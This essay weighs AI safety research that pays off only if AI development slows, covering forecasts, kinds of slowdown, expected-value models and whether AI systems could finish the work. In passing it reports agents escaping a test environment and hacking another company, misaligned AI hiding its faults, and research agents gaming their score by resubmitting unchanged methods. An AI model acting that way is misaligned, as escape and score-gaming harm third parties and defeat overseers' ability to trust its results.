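# Valuing AI safety research that pays off only if AI development slows down

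## Slowdowns in AI and the research that would need one

A slowdown in AI is any period in which the capabilities of the most advanced systems grow much more slowly than the prior trend, whatever the cause. Governments could cause one by treaty or law. One could also happen without anyone wanting it, if current methods stop producing gains or investors withdraw their money.

Some projects in AI safety research, the field that tries to prevent advanced AI from causing large-scale harm, can produce something useful within months. Others would take a decade or more, and many forecasters expect dangerous AI systems sooner than that. These slow projects are pause-contingent, meaning that most of their expected benefit arises only if a slowdown gives them more years. People who fund or join them are betting on a slowdown, even if they don't think of it that way.

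### Basic terms

Frontier models are the most capable AI models of their day. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by its capabilities and sets no fixed threshold for size or training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model), so the models that count as frontier change as the technology advances. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic produce these models in training runs, which use large data centres for weeks or months to adjust a model's internal numbers until it performs well.

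Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking. A misaligned system may pursue other goals and still pass every test.

Takeover risk is the risk that AI systems gain enough power to override human decisions and that people cannot take it back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) covers a related risk, "loss of control", which it classes with malfunctions. Opinions on the size of the risk vary widely. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (July 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, said he considers loss of control more likely than not if companies keep racing each other. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that many of the premises behind such warnings are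 still strongly disputed.

AI timelines are estimates of how long AI will take to reach some milestone. People disagree about them partly because they often have different milestones in mind.

### How soon forecasters expect advanced AI

The shortest prominent forecasts are now for 2027. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. By this they mean, roughly, that an AI company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, one of the group, had put only even odds on the superhuman researcher arriving before 2029.

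A report by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, moved them most. Four of its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They found that the benchmark capabilities of the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. This evidence is weaker than the size of the update suggests. METR would not be surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and Anthropic redacted the most important data before publication. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI released richer data about its own models the following week and found only a small increase in their rate of progress on a similar measure. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a newsletter post that surveys the reactions, accepts the direction of the change but puts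 the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50 per cent.

Other forecasts are much later. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compares two forecasts. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI) for 2027 without defining it. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and forecasters with strong track records, got a median answer of 2050. Its demanding definition requires AI to outperform professionals in the top tenth across the large majority of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The survey also closed in May 2026, six months before the METR report.

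So the 23 years between these dates reflect different milestones as well as disagreement about speed. An AI that can do AI research might exist for years before one that meets the Institute's standard. Some of the gap also comes from a technical dispute over whether the current approach to AI will work. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* said that the dates under discussion in early 2026 ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and that later dates came mostly from people who expect the current approach to fail. Those people are, in effect, already forecasting a slowdown.

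Forecasters' recent errors give some reason to discount the late dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had expected too little. Superforecasters, the people with the best records on geopolitical questions, were among the furthest off. Leaders of AI companies had expected slightly too much. Still, 18 months of results cannot settle a date decades away.

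### Four kinds of slowdown

AI progress depends on training runs, growth in computing power, algorithmic research (the search for methods that get more out of the same computing power), and funding for all three. A slowdown rarely stops all of these at once, so it helps to ask who or what causes each kind of slowdown, which inputs it stops, and whether anyone can reverse it at will.

| Kind | Cause | What stops | Reversible at will? |
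|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated halt | An agreement among the leading AI states | Training runs beyond the agreed limit; chip production and some algorithmic research may go on | Yes, by the states that signed |
| Regulatory brake | National law or official oversight | Particular training runs or releases in one country | Yes, by that country's government |
| Scaling plateau | Limits of the current technical methods | The gains from more compute and data, while research goes on | No; it ends when someone finds a better method |
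| Investment bust | Investors and lenders withdraw | Funding, then growth in compute and hiring | No; it ends when money returns |

A coordinated halt may cap AI development without ending it. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed proposal that Kokotajlo's team published in 2026, the United States and China make a deal that each can verify. They prohibit the rapid progress that would come from AI automating its own development, which delays superintelligence (AI far beyond the best human experts) until about 2040. Either state could leave the deal, and the world's stock of chips would have kept growing in the meantime. Kokotajlo estimates that a race resumed after some years might use ten or even a hundred times more computing power than it would have had at the start. This stored-up capacity is usually called compute overhang. To address it, Plan A proposes building new data centres in a way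 that lets the rival state destroy them if the deal collapses.

A single government can impose a regulatory brake on AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a law that would require companies to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it. Regulators could block training, internal use or commercial release if they judged the risks unacceptable. This falls far short of a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and his main worry about a stop is that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Because a brake in one country leaves others free to continue, its effect on worldwide progress depends on how far ahead that country is.

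AI development can also slow through a company pause, in which a developer chooses to delay training or release. This works like a small regulatory brake, but no law requires it and the company can lift it at any time. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic moved the first stage of training for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and assigned more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that Amodei considers the delay substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

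Nobody chooses a scaling plateau, and it is hard to recognise while it is happening. In autumn 2024, headlines declared the death of scaling, which means improving models by training them with ever more compute and data. GPT-4.5 then disappointed many people when OpenAI released it in February 2025, and GPT-5 used less compute in its first training stage than its predecessor had. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* set out the case that both had temporary causes: companies had too few chips for the next large step, and their researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. A true plateau would persist after the chips arrived, because each additional chip would improve performance too little. Algorithmic research would continue in the meantime, and a discovery could end the plateau without warning.

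Recent capability gains came alongside huge infusions of funding and computing power, and Mother Jones notes that neither is certain to continue. In an investment bust, new construction and the largest training runs would probably be cut first, while existing data centres would keep operating and some researchers would keep improving methods on them. A government could replace part of the lost money but could not order private investors to return. A plateau might well cause a bust, since investors would have less reason to pay for larger models that were no better than the old ones.

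A warning shot is a harmful or alarming AI incident, short of catastrophe, that makes a danger clear to people who can act on it. It can trigger a halt or a brake, but it is not a fifth kind of slowdown because it does not stop anything by itself. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models. Amodei later named the attack as one of two developments that convinced him progress had to slow, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). Any slowdown after the attack still depended on a series of human decisions, each of which could have gone the other way. A slowdown can also happen without a warning shot. Amodei said that no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay in November.

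### Five research agendas and the time they need

AI companies produce new models every few months, but in the interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo says that safety research probably needs more time than that. He thinks even a decade would probably not be enough if only humans did the research. One reason is that a capable, misaligned AI might hide its faults until it no longer needed to, so developers lack the quick and reliable feedback that lets engineers learn from mistakes. He also expects that on the way to superintelligence, developers would have to stop several times, reassess, and perhaps restart some training runs with a different design. Amodei is more hopeful and believes that companies can build AI safely at a moderated pace.

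Five agendas serve as examples from here on, and their needs differ widely.

Researchers in the mathematical theory of agents, often called agent foundations, look for theorems about systems that hold beliefs, pursue goals and reason about a world that they are part of. They hope to learn, before anyone builds a very powerful AI, which designs would keep their intended goals and accept correction. Much of this research is serial, meaning that each step has to follow the last, so adding people cannot make up for a lack of time. There is no agreed estimate of how long the work would take. Kokotajlo doubts that a decade of purely human work would be enough, which suggests well over ten years. Plan A leaves the related goal of provably safe systems to its final stage, when vast numbers of AI researchers could help.

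Frontier models are built on neural networks, which consist of enormous quantities of numbers that the training process sets, not engineers. Research on full interpretability aims to translate an entire network into steps that a person can follow, so that a hidden goal would show up before it did harm. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that developers still understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside their models. Plan A relies on interpretability, among other tools, to produce honest AIs at the level of top human experts by the mid-2030s. That allows most of a decade for the work, and even then Plan A does not predict a guarantee for every situation.

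Safety engineering for current models improves the systems that companies already have or are about to train. It includes cleaner training data, monitors for model behavior, and protection against theft. A round of this work takes weeks or months, about as long as Anthropic's delay. More time would help, but the work is useful even without a slowdown, so it is a good comparison for the other four.

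Verification technology would let one state check that another's data centres stay within an agreed limit. It consists of monitoring devices for computing hardware and auditing tools that do not expose private data. Kokotajlo's team estimates that about 99 per cent of the relevant computing power sits in large data centres that states could declare, and that the first hardware would cost several billion dollars. In the scenario discussed in the interview, an American president considers a deal in 2028 or 2029, so the devices would have to be ready in two or three years. They would also have to exist before a halt begins, since neither state has much reason to sign a deal it cannot check.

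Human intelligence enhancement aims to make people smarter by selecting or editing embryos, or by treating adult brains with drugs or devices. Its advocates hope that smarter researchers could solve alignment problems that current researchers cannot. The genetic route would take at least two decades regardless of funding, because a child born in 2027 would not begin a research career until the late 2040s. Methods that work on adults might be faster if anyone can develop them.

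Apart from that biological minimum, these durations are guesses, mostly from people who want a slowdown. They still show how much depends on the timeline. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, only safety engineering clearly fits into the time left. If AGI arrives in 2050, interpretability and perhaps agent theory could finish without a slowdown, and the first children of an enhancement programme might have recently started work. Someone with short timelines may therefore consider an agenda pause-contingent when someone with long timelines considers it an ordinary long-term project. For those who take the short forecasts seriously, the value of the slow agendas depends on how likely a slowdown is and what the research would achieve during one.

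## Expected value of research that pays only if there is a slowdown

Choosing a research agenda under this much uncertainty means comparing bets. The usual method is to compare their expected values, where expected value is the sum of the possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability.

### The formula

For work that aims to prevent an AI takeover, the sum looks like this:

V = Σ p(s) × r(s) × v(s)

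V is the value of one unit of work, such as one researcher's year. Each s is a scenario, such as a coordinated halt, an investment bust, or no slowdown, and Σ means adding up the products for all scenarios. The scenarios must not overlap and must cover every possibility, so that their probabilities, p(s), add up to 100 per cent.

The risk reduction, r(s), is the number of percentage points by which the work lowers the probability of a takeover if the scenario occurs. The comparison is with the same world without the work, so results that others would have produced anyway do not count.

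The last term, v(s), is the value of the future that people secure in that scenario if they avoid a takeover. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note from Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that this value varies a lot. It compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It rates the future as 30 to 50 per cent more valuable in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, mainly because a very early and fast transition makes it easier for a handful of people to seize power. It also rates the future as 55 to 90 per cent more valuable in the 2035 case than in the 2045 case, mainly because authoritarian governments would probably have more influence by 2045.

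These judgements are rough, and Forethought says it is less confident in them than in its usual work. They also apply only imperfectly to slowdowns, because the cause of a delay affects what happens after it. If AI takes until 2035 because each improvement is hard to find, the last stage of progress to superintelligence is probably slow too, and institutions have time to respond. If a treaty caused the delay, the improvements might still be easy to find, and a compute overhang could make that last stage faster once the treaty ends.

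The product of the second and third terms is the work's leverage, or how much a given effort improves the outcome if a particular scenario occurs. People who argue about slow research often appear to disagree about probability when they actually disagree about leverage.

### An illustrative example

Suppose there are only two scenarios, a slowdown and no slowdown, and the future is equally valuable in both. Agenda A, a slow project in the mathematical theory of agents, cuts takeover risk by 4 percentage points in a slowdown and 0.1 without one. Agenda B, safety engineering, cuts it by 1 point in a slowdown and 0.5 without one. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured anything like them.

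If p is the probability of a slowdown, A is worth 4p + 0.1(1 − p) points and B is worth 1p + 0.5(1 − p) points. They are equal when p is about 12 per cent.

| Probability of a slowdown | Agenda A (points) | Agenda B (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| 11.8% | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 30% | 1.27 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 2.05 | 0.75 |

A quicker way to find the break-even point is to compare only the gaps between the agendas. B is ahead by 0.4 points without a slowdown, and A is ahead by 3 points with one. So A has the higher expected value whenever the odds of a slowdown are higher than 0.4 to 3, or 2 to 15.

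The threshold is low mostly because A is assumed to cut risk by 4 points in a slowdown, which is also the number a real researcher would know least about. If A cut risk by 2 points in a slowdown, the break-even probability would rise to 29 per cent. At 1.5 points it would be 44 per cent, and at 1 point or less A could never be the better choice. The threshold depends less on the value of the future. If a future secured after a slowdown were worth 40 per cent more than one secured without it, the break-even probability would fall from 12 to 9 per cent. If it were worth 20 per cent less, the break-even probability would rise to 14 per cent.

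### What a defender of slow research has to assume

Preferring research that pays off only if there is a slowdown makes sense only if a slowdown is likely enough and would last long enough, the research would help during it and has to start beforehand, and others would not do the research anyway.

Most of A's expected value is proportional to the probability of a slowdown, and the rest is the small benefit it has without one. The threshold in the example is low enough that someone can defend A without expecting a slowdown, as long as they take the possibility seriously. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* (2026) went much further after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, calling a pause or slowdown of AI research "pretty likely". That is one writer's impression, given without a numerical probability, and it covers everything from a few weeks' delay to a long halt.

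Slow research can also pay off without a slowdown if advanced AI takes longer than expected. TsviBT (2026) uses this argument in *FAQ: Isn’t AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* to defend the genetic route to human intelligence enhancement. Suppose that AGI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't arrived yet, and that a project would make the world safe in 40 years instead of 50. The project then helps if AGI arrives between those two dates, which has a probability of 0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 5 per cent. With a 10 per cent chance each year, the probability is still about 1 per cent.

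That calculation treats AGI before the safe date as a catastrophe and AGI after it as harmless. It also depends heavily on the yearly chance of AGI. At 30 per cent a year, which gives roughly even odds of AGI within two years, the same project is worth less than a ten-thousandth of a percentage point. For people who believe the shortest forecasts, nearly all the value of such a project therefore has to come from a slowdown, or from the possibility that their forecast is badly wrong.

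The formula should use the probability of a slowdown at least as long as the project needs, because a project that needs ten years may produce almost nothing in three. Anthropic's short delay in November is a slowdown of a kind, but it does not help agent theory. Suppose the chance of any slowdown is 30 per cent, but only a third of slowdowns last long enough for A. If the shorter ones change nothing for either agenda, A is worth 0.49 points and B 0.55, whereas A was worth nearly twice as much as B when every slowdown was assumed to be long enough.

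The work may also fail to help however long the slowdown lasts. A theory of agents might describe systems that nobody ends up building. A halt on training would also deprive researchers of new models to test their ideas on, so they could spend years refining a mistake. Even people who want to use a long pause disagree about what to do with it. TsviBT thinks alignment might take people with today's abilities more than 50 years, and so prefers to spend the time on producing more capable people. That plan loses much of its purpose if alignment is easier than he thinks, but if he is right, agent theory has much less than 4 points to offer.

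The need to start A before a slowdown matters because the formula counts only what today's work adds. If researchers could begin A on the first day of a slowdown and finish it just as well, doing it now would not improve the outcome in that scenario. Whether they could is much disputed.

Finally, other people might do the work. If they would achieve 3 of A's 4 points anyway, an extra contributor adds only the remaining point. B then does just as well in a slowdown and better without one. This is a serious problem for slow research, since a slowdown gives governments and philanthropists time to notice the danger and fund safety work. Forethought expects this on longer timelines in general, and also expects fewer great opportunities for people who started early. The counterargument is that some fields still attract few people. TsviBT asks whether a person would rather be the 3,000th to work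 on AI safety or the third to work on accelerating intelligence enhancement. But TsviBT also notes that fertility medicine and genetics already drive much of the underlying technology, which reduces how much a newcomer can add.

### Playing to your outs

Many people who work on slow agendas explain the choice with a phrase from card games, "playing to your outs." An out is a card that would still let a losing player win. When a player is far behind, modest moves that limit the damage usually only delay defeat. It is better to identify the outs and play as if one of them might come, even if it probably won't.

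Ladish (2022), in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, brought the phrase "play to your outs" to AI safety from the card game Magic: The Gathering. He was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had argued that humanity was very likely doomed and should aim to "die with dignity", by which he meant raising the odds of survival as far as possible. Ladish accepted that goal but thought the name would demoralise people. He expected people who keep looking for a way to win to do more good than people who see themselves as dying.

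One argument for pause-contingent research is that if AI development continues at its current speed, disaster is likely and no available effort would change that much, whereas a slowdown would make success possible and effort would start to matter. On this view, people should choose the work that would help most in a slowdown, even if they don't expect one.

This fits the expected-value formula without any special rule for desperate situations. When r(s) is close to zero in the likely scenario, nearly all the value must come from the unlikely ones. The argument holds only if effort achieves this little when the outlook is bad, and the usual reason for thinking so is the logistic success curve.

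### The logistic success curve

The logistic model assumes that each unit of good work multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 20 per cent chance of success means odds of 1 to 4. The probability of success is P = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where e is about 2.718 and x is everything that helps, such as research, time and competent institutions, minus the difficulty of the problem. Each unit of work adds the same amount to x. Plotted against x, P forms an S-shape that is nearly flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and nearly flat at the top.

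Take a piece of work that doubles the odds of success.

| Chance of success before | Chance of success after | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 |

The same work gains about 17 times as much when P is 50 per cent as when P is 1 per cent. For very small contributions the ratio is about 25, because the curve's slope, P(1 − P), is 0.25 at 50 per cent and about 0.01 at 1 per cent.

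The S-shape makes sense if nobody knows how hard the problem is. A little extra research changes the outcome only if the problem is slightly too hard to solve without it, since people would solve an easier problem anyway and the extra research wouldn't be enough to solve a much harder one. This supports some S-shaped curve, but nobody has shown that AI safety follows this particular one.

On this model, an unlikely slowdown could account for most of the expected value of safety work. Suppose that the chance of avoiding takeover is 1 per cent without a slowdown and 50 per cent with one, and that a slowdown has a 10 per cent probability. Work that doubles the odds of avoiding takeover in either case gains an expected 0.1 × 16.7 = 1.7 percentage points from the slowdown scenario and 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.9 points from the other. The slowdown scenario therefore provides about two-thirds of the value,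 even though the work is no better suited to it.

This result depends on pessimism about what happens without a slowdown, so concentrating on slowdown worlds makes sense mainly for people who are already convinced that success is very unlikely otherwise. Suppose instead that the chance of success is 80 per cent without a slowdown and 95 per cent with one. Doubling the odds of success then adds 8.9 percentage points without a slowdown but only 2.4 with one, because the problem is already close to solved. Someone who thinks, like Amodei, that companies can probably build AI safely at a moderated pace has little reason to concentrate on worlds with a long halt. Someone who agrees with Kokotajlo that a continued race will more likely than not end in loss of control has more reason to, but far less than someone who puts the chance of success without a slowdown at 1 per cent.

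### Wishful conditioning

The most common complaint about the card-game idea is that it encourages people to plan for a pleasant world rather than a likely one. Yudkowsky warned against basing plans on comforting but unlikely assumptions, and Ladish conceded that his slogan carried that risk.

In the worked example, a researcher who thinks a slowdown has a 5 per cent chance may say "we need a slowdown anyway, so let's assume we get one". Under that assumption, A is worth 4 points and B is worth 1, so A looks better. The assumption is a mistake, because with a 5 per cent chance of a slowdown, A has an expected value of 0.30 points and B has 0.53. Choosing A gives up more than 40 per cent of the available expected value.

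Ladish answered that assuming something because it is comfortable differs from working on something that has to go right for humanity to survive. He thought any plausible plan would need several things to go right, and that it was reasonable to pick one and start working on it, even with low hopes for the rest. This argument supports research that depends on a slowdown only if a slowdown is necessary, and Kokotajlo and Amodei disagree about whether it is.

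Commenters on his essay raised the deeper problem that nobody can list the outs for AI, whereas card players can list theirs because they know what is in their deck. A researcher who plays only to the outs they can think of may damage others they haven't noticed. One commenter added that an out might be that the situation is less bad than it looks, in which case ordinary useful moves are better than a desperate gamble. For AI safety, this would mean that alignment is easier than the pessimists believe and that safety engineering on current models solves much of the problem. A pessimist who had abandoned that work for agent theory would then have withdrawn effort that could have changed the outcome.

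I find this the most persuasive of the objections.

 It needs no claim about anyone's motives, only the fact that confident pessimists are sometimes wrong.

### Stacked assumptions

A single unlikely assumption may be worth making if the payoff is large enough, but adding more causes problems. A commenter on the same essay recalled Yudkowsky saying that a person can make such an assumption about once before it becomes a bad idea.

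Suppose, again only for illustration, that there is a 20 per cent chance of a coordinated halt, a 30 per cent chance that a halt lasts ten years, a 20 per cent chance that agent theory succeeds in that time, and a 50 per cent chance that developers can use the result. The chance of all four is 0.6 per cent, even though each step sounds possible. If success would cut takeover risk by as much as 50 percentage points, the project is worth 0.3 points, about half of what B is worth at the same 20 per cent chance of a slowdown.

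Multiplying in this way can give too low an estimate, because meeting one condition may make the others more likely. Governments worried enough to stop AI development for ten years would probably also fund the theory and insist that developers use it. Each later probability should therefore be conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* (2026) recommends laying out all the main routes to a good outcome, then favouring those that depend on the fewest conditions. It cites a report by Barnett and Scher, who favour building the means to halt AI development and then halting it, partly because this plan can succeed in several ways. Verification technology does better on that test than agent theory because, although it needs governments that want a deal, it doesn't also need a scientific breakthrough of unknown difficulty.

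### If nothing can work in the near term

A more radical case for slow research doesn't require a slowdown to be likely. *If no near-term alignment strategy, research should aim for the long-term* assumes that AI will probably cause a catastrophe soon and that no available approach can reduce the chance of that. Near-term work is useless under these assumptions. Long-term work is therefore the better choice, because it has some chance of mattering even though it will probably never be completed. The essay applies this argument to foundational research and to recruiting and training researchers.

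The logic is valid, but the second premise has to be almost exactly true. If a slowdown has a 1 per cent chance and A is ahead of B by 3 points when it happens, B needs a lead of only about 0.03 points in the other 99 per cent of cases to be the better choice. The essay does not take the view that near-term work is useless, and it supports funding a variety of projects because some might work soon. A commenter objected that nobody could be confident that near-term work is useless, since researchers had hardly tried most near-term approaches.

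Pessimism about near-term research can also be a reason to look for alternatives to research. *We won’t solve post-alignment problems by doing research* (2026) considers the problems that would remain even if AI systems reliably did what people intended. Some of them resemble philosophical questions on which people have made little progress in 300 years, and the author doesn't expect much in the next ten. The paper proposes, among other things, pausing frontier development instead of hoping to finish the research in time.

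The formula above treats the probability of a slowdown as fixed, but this proposal is meant to raise it. In the earlier case, where a slowdown lifts the chance of success from 1 to 50 per cent, each percentage point added to the probability of a slowdown reduces the risk by about half a percentage point. A campaign would have to make a slowdown about five percentage points more likely to match the research that doubled the odds.

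The two kinds of work also depend on each other. A pause that produces no lasting solution only postpones the danger, so TsviBT wants the slow research to be under way before a pause begins. TsviBT argues that if there is only one long-term solution, reaching it a year sooner is worth as much as extending the pause by a year.

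## Whether the work can wait, or be finished by AI systems

The case for safety research that pays off only if AI development slows down assumes that this slow work has to begin before the slowdown, and that nobody, including AI systems, could finish it without one. Researchers who otherwise agree about AI risk disagree about both assumptions.

### The argument for waiting

Suppose a researcher can choose between a project that pays off in one year and one that takes fifteen. The deferral argument is that the short project should come first, because only it can help if advanced AI is close, and there will be time for the long one later if advanced AI is far off. Applied to slowdowns, the argument implies that people should do safety engineering now and switch to agent theory when a halt begins. Switching from theory to engineering is harder, because someone who learns that time is short cannot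 recover the years already spent on theory.

In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney adds that it is easier to predict how developers will build advanced AI if they build it soon, which makes it easier to choose useful work. Safety work is also likely to be more neglected if AI arrives early.

The philosopher Toby Ord made an early version of the case in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. He thought that specific research done then could easily have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. It might address the wrong risk or take the wrong approach, other people might have done it anyway, and later tools might have made it easier. But he was considering a wait of 25 to 35 years, so the discount should be smaller for people who expect any slowdown to come within a few years. He made exceptions for training, recruitment and work that shows which direction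 to take. He was less sure about an exception for research with many successive steps, since examples from business suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

### What an early start adds

Suppose an agenda needs 12 years of serial work and some people start it three years before a slowdown. Their head start decides whether the work gets done only if the slowdown lasts at least nine years but less than twelve. If it lasts less than nine years, nobody will finish, and if it lasts twelve or more, people who start on its first day will finish too. In general, if an agenda needs D years and has a head start of k years, the head start is decisive only when the slowdown's length, L, satisfies D − k ≤ L < D.

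This can greatly weaken the case for slow research. Agenda A in the earlier example cut takeover risk by 4 percentage points in a slowdown. If only one slowdown in ten has a length within the window, the early start accounts for just 0.4 of those points, and safety engineering, at 1 point, is the better choice whether or not a slowdown comes. The calculation undervalues an early start if partial results are useful or finishing sooner is safer. Still, defenders of slow research need to explain why late starters would lose more than a few calendar years.

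One explanation is that they would have nobody to do the work. Forethought responds to the deferral argument that not all work for long timelines "can be costlessly deferred", and notes that short timelines leave little time to train new researchers. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord lists founding a field, completing a PhD and teaching promising students among the things that take years to pay off. When he first met Allan Dafoe ten years earlier, Dafoe was still trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. If late starters in the example first had to spend four years training people, they would need 16 years in all, and an early start would decide the outcome of any slowdown lasting from nine to just under 16 years. That supports teaching and recruitment more directly than research, although students usually learn research from people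 who are doing it.

The argument also depends on how much of the work is serial. In *a note about differential technological development*, the alignment researcher Nate Soares gives a hypothetical example in which alignment needs 1,000 person-years of work. People can split 900 of these into five-year pieces and work on them in parallel. The other 100 form four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people join. If AGI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years leaves too little time for the 25-year pieces, even if researchers finish all the parallel work in exchange. Soares thinks theory is mostly serial, because researchers may have to replace their field's basic concepts before they can see the problem clearly, and sometimes only a new generation manages that. A commenter agreed about theory and contrasted it with engineering, which speeds up greatly in wartime. The commenter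 also said that researchers may need results from parallel work to learn which serial work is worth doing.

Finally, people may need a research plan ready on the day a slowdown starts. Ord expects the uncertainty about timelines to last until events are under way, when it will be too late for anything but "knee-jerk responses". A government that had just agreed to a halt would probably fund whatever credible proposals it could find. This is a good reason to write the plan in advance, but a few people can do that, so it doesn't justify moving most of a field.

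The replies apply to the five example agendas roughly as follows.

| Agenda | Is much of it serial? | Would training delay a late start? | What must be ready on the first day? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of agents | Yes, probably | Yes, by years | A research plan and some trained people |
| Full interpretability | In part | Less, since AI engineers could move into it | A research plan |
| Safety engineering | No | Little | Nothing new, since the work is under way |
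| Verification technology | Only testing and manufacture | Little | Working devices |
| Genetic enhancement | Yes, because children have to grow up | Yes, but alongside the other delays | A research plan |

The case for starting immediately is clearest for verification technology. Little of that work is serial, but states need the devices before they can agree to a halt. Saving a few years on the genetic route matters only if the slowdown would last close to two decades anyway. Interpretability is the easiest of the slow agendas to defer. Soares thinks that, with good enough tools, many people could study an artificial mind in parallel, although a commenter noted that working out how to interpret current networks at all may be serial.

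### Handing unfinished research to AI systems

In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Vladimir Nesov (2025) argues that slow research is worth doing even if humans never have time to finish it. He expects AI systems to take over much of alignment research at some point, perhaps shortly before they become dangerous. Even incomplete research done now adds to the directions that people understand well enough to hand over, which lets them write better instructions and rely less on the AI's own judgement about what is worth pursuing. Nesov therefore wants as much partial progress as possible before the hand-off, especially in agent theory, which has few uses in the meantime.

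If he is right, agent theory is useful even if AI development doesn't slow down. Most replies to his post are about how useful it would be in that case.

Nikola Jurkovic replied that somebody has to direct the AI systems to work on the agenda. He argued that if the leaders of AI companies don't respect a line of research, their systems probably won't pursue it and the human work will be wasted, so researchers should put more effort into making their agenda credible. John Wentworth, who posts as johnswentworth, disagreed because companies sell access to nearly their best models, which outsiders can direct at any problem they like. Lucas Teixeira answered that the companies also control most of the computing power, and that during a rapid acceleration they would keep more of it for their own research. Outsiders might then finish sooner than they would have without AI, but still after someone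 had built a catastrophic system.

Charbel-Raphaël, another commenter, accepted that a half-finished paper on decision theory is probably better than nothing, but guessed that short timelines cut the usefulness of such research "by probably a factor of 10". The research also takes time away from monitoring current models and from policy work. If the theory is wrong, handing it over could entrench a mistake. He also suspected that theorists like the argument because it gives them a reason to continue.

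A commenter called Haiku objected that the AI systems people would hand the research to are themselves misaligned. This is a serious problem for agent theory, since its purpose is to show how to build an AI that people can trust. A commenter on Soares's essay proposed a way around it called "alignment escape velocity", in which developers use methods that are good enough for today's systems to get help with aligning slightly more capable ones, and repeat. But alignment has to stay ahead of capabilities at each step, and the commenter expected that in practice this would require an agreement not to build AI faster than people can align it, so this kind of hand-off would also depend on a slowdown.

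### Research with a score and research without one

Two studies published in 2026 give some idea of what AI systems can do with a research problem. Both mainly used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, but their results suggest opposite conclusions.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested AI agents on ten kinds of bad behaviour that researchers can already measure with standard tests, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). For each one, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, applied it to a small model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and received a score. The score combined three to five tests and was zero if the method failed to improve on any of them. The agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model,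 and a separate program rejected methods that damaged the small model's general abilities.

For all ten behaviours, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the behaviours, from 28 researchers who had up to eight hours each. The agents beat the best human idea in all seven cases, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance.

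One finding bears directly on Nesov's argument. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from a human researcher's idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and found that the human ideas made no measurable difference. But every run also began with a survey of existing literature, much of it by humans, so the comparison does not show that human research fails to steer AI systems usefully. In a test on sycophancy, removing the survey reduced the share of the problem that the agents solved from 29 to 21 per cent, though this compares only one run of each kind. Almost all (98 per cent) of the agents' methods for sycophancy built on one earlier approach from the literature. Published research therefore seems to have steered the agents a good deal.

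*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on research with no automatic score. It used the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. An agent had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 to spend on running the model and further credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

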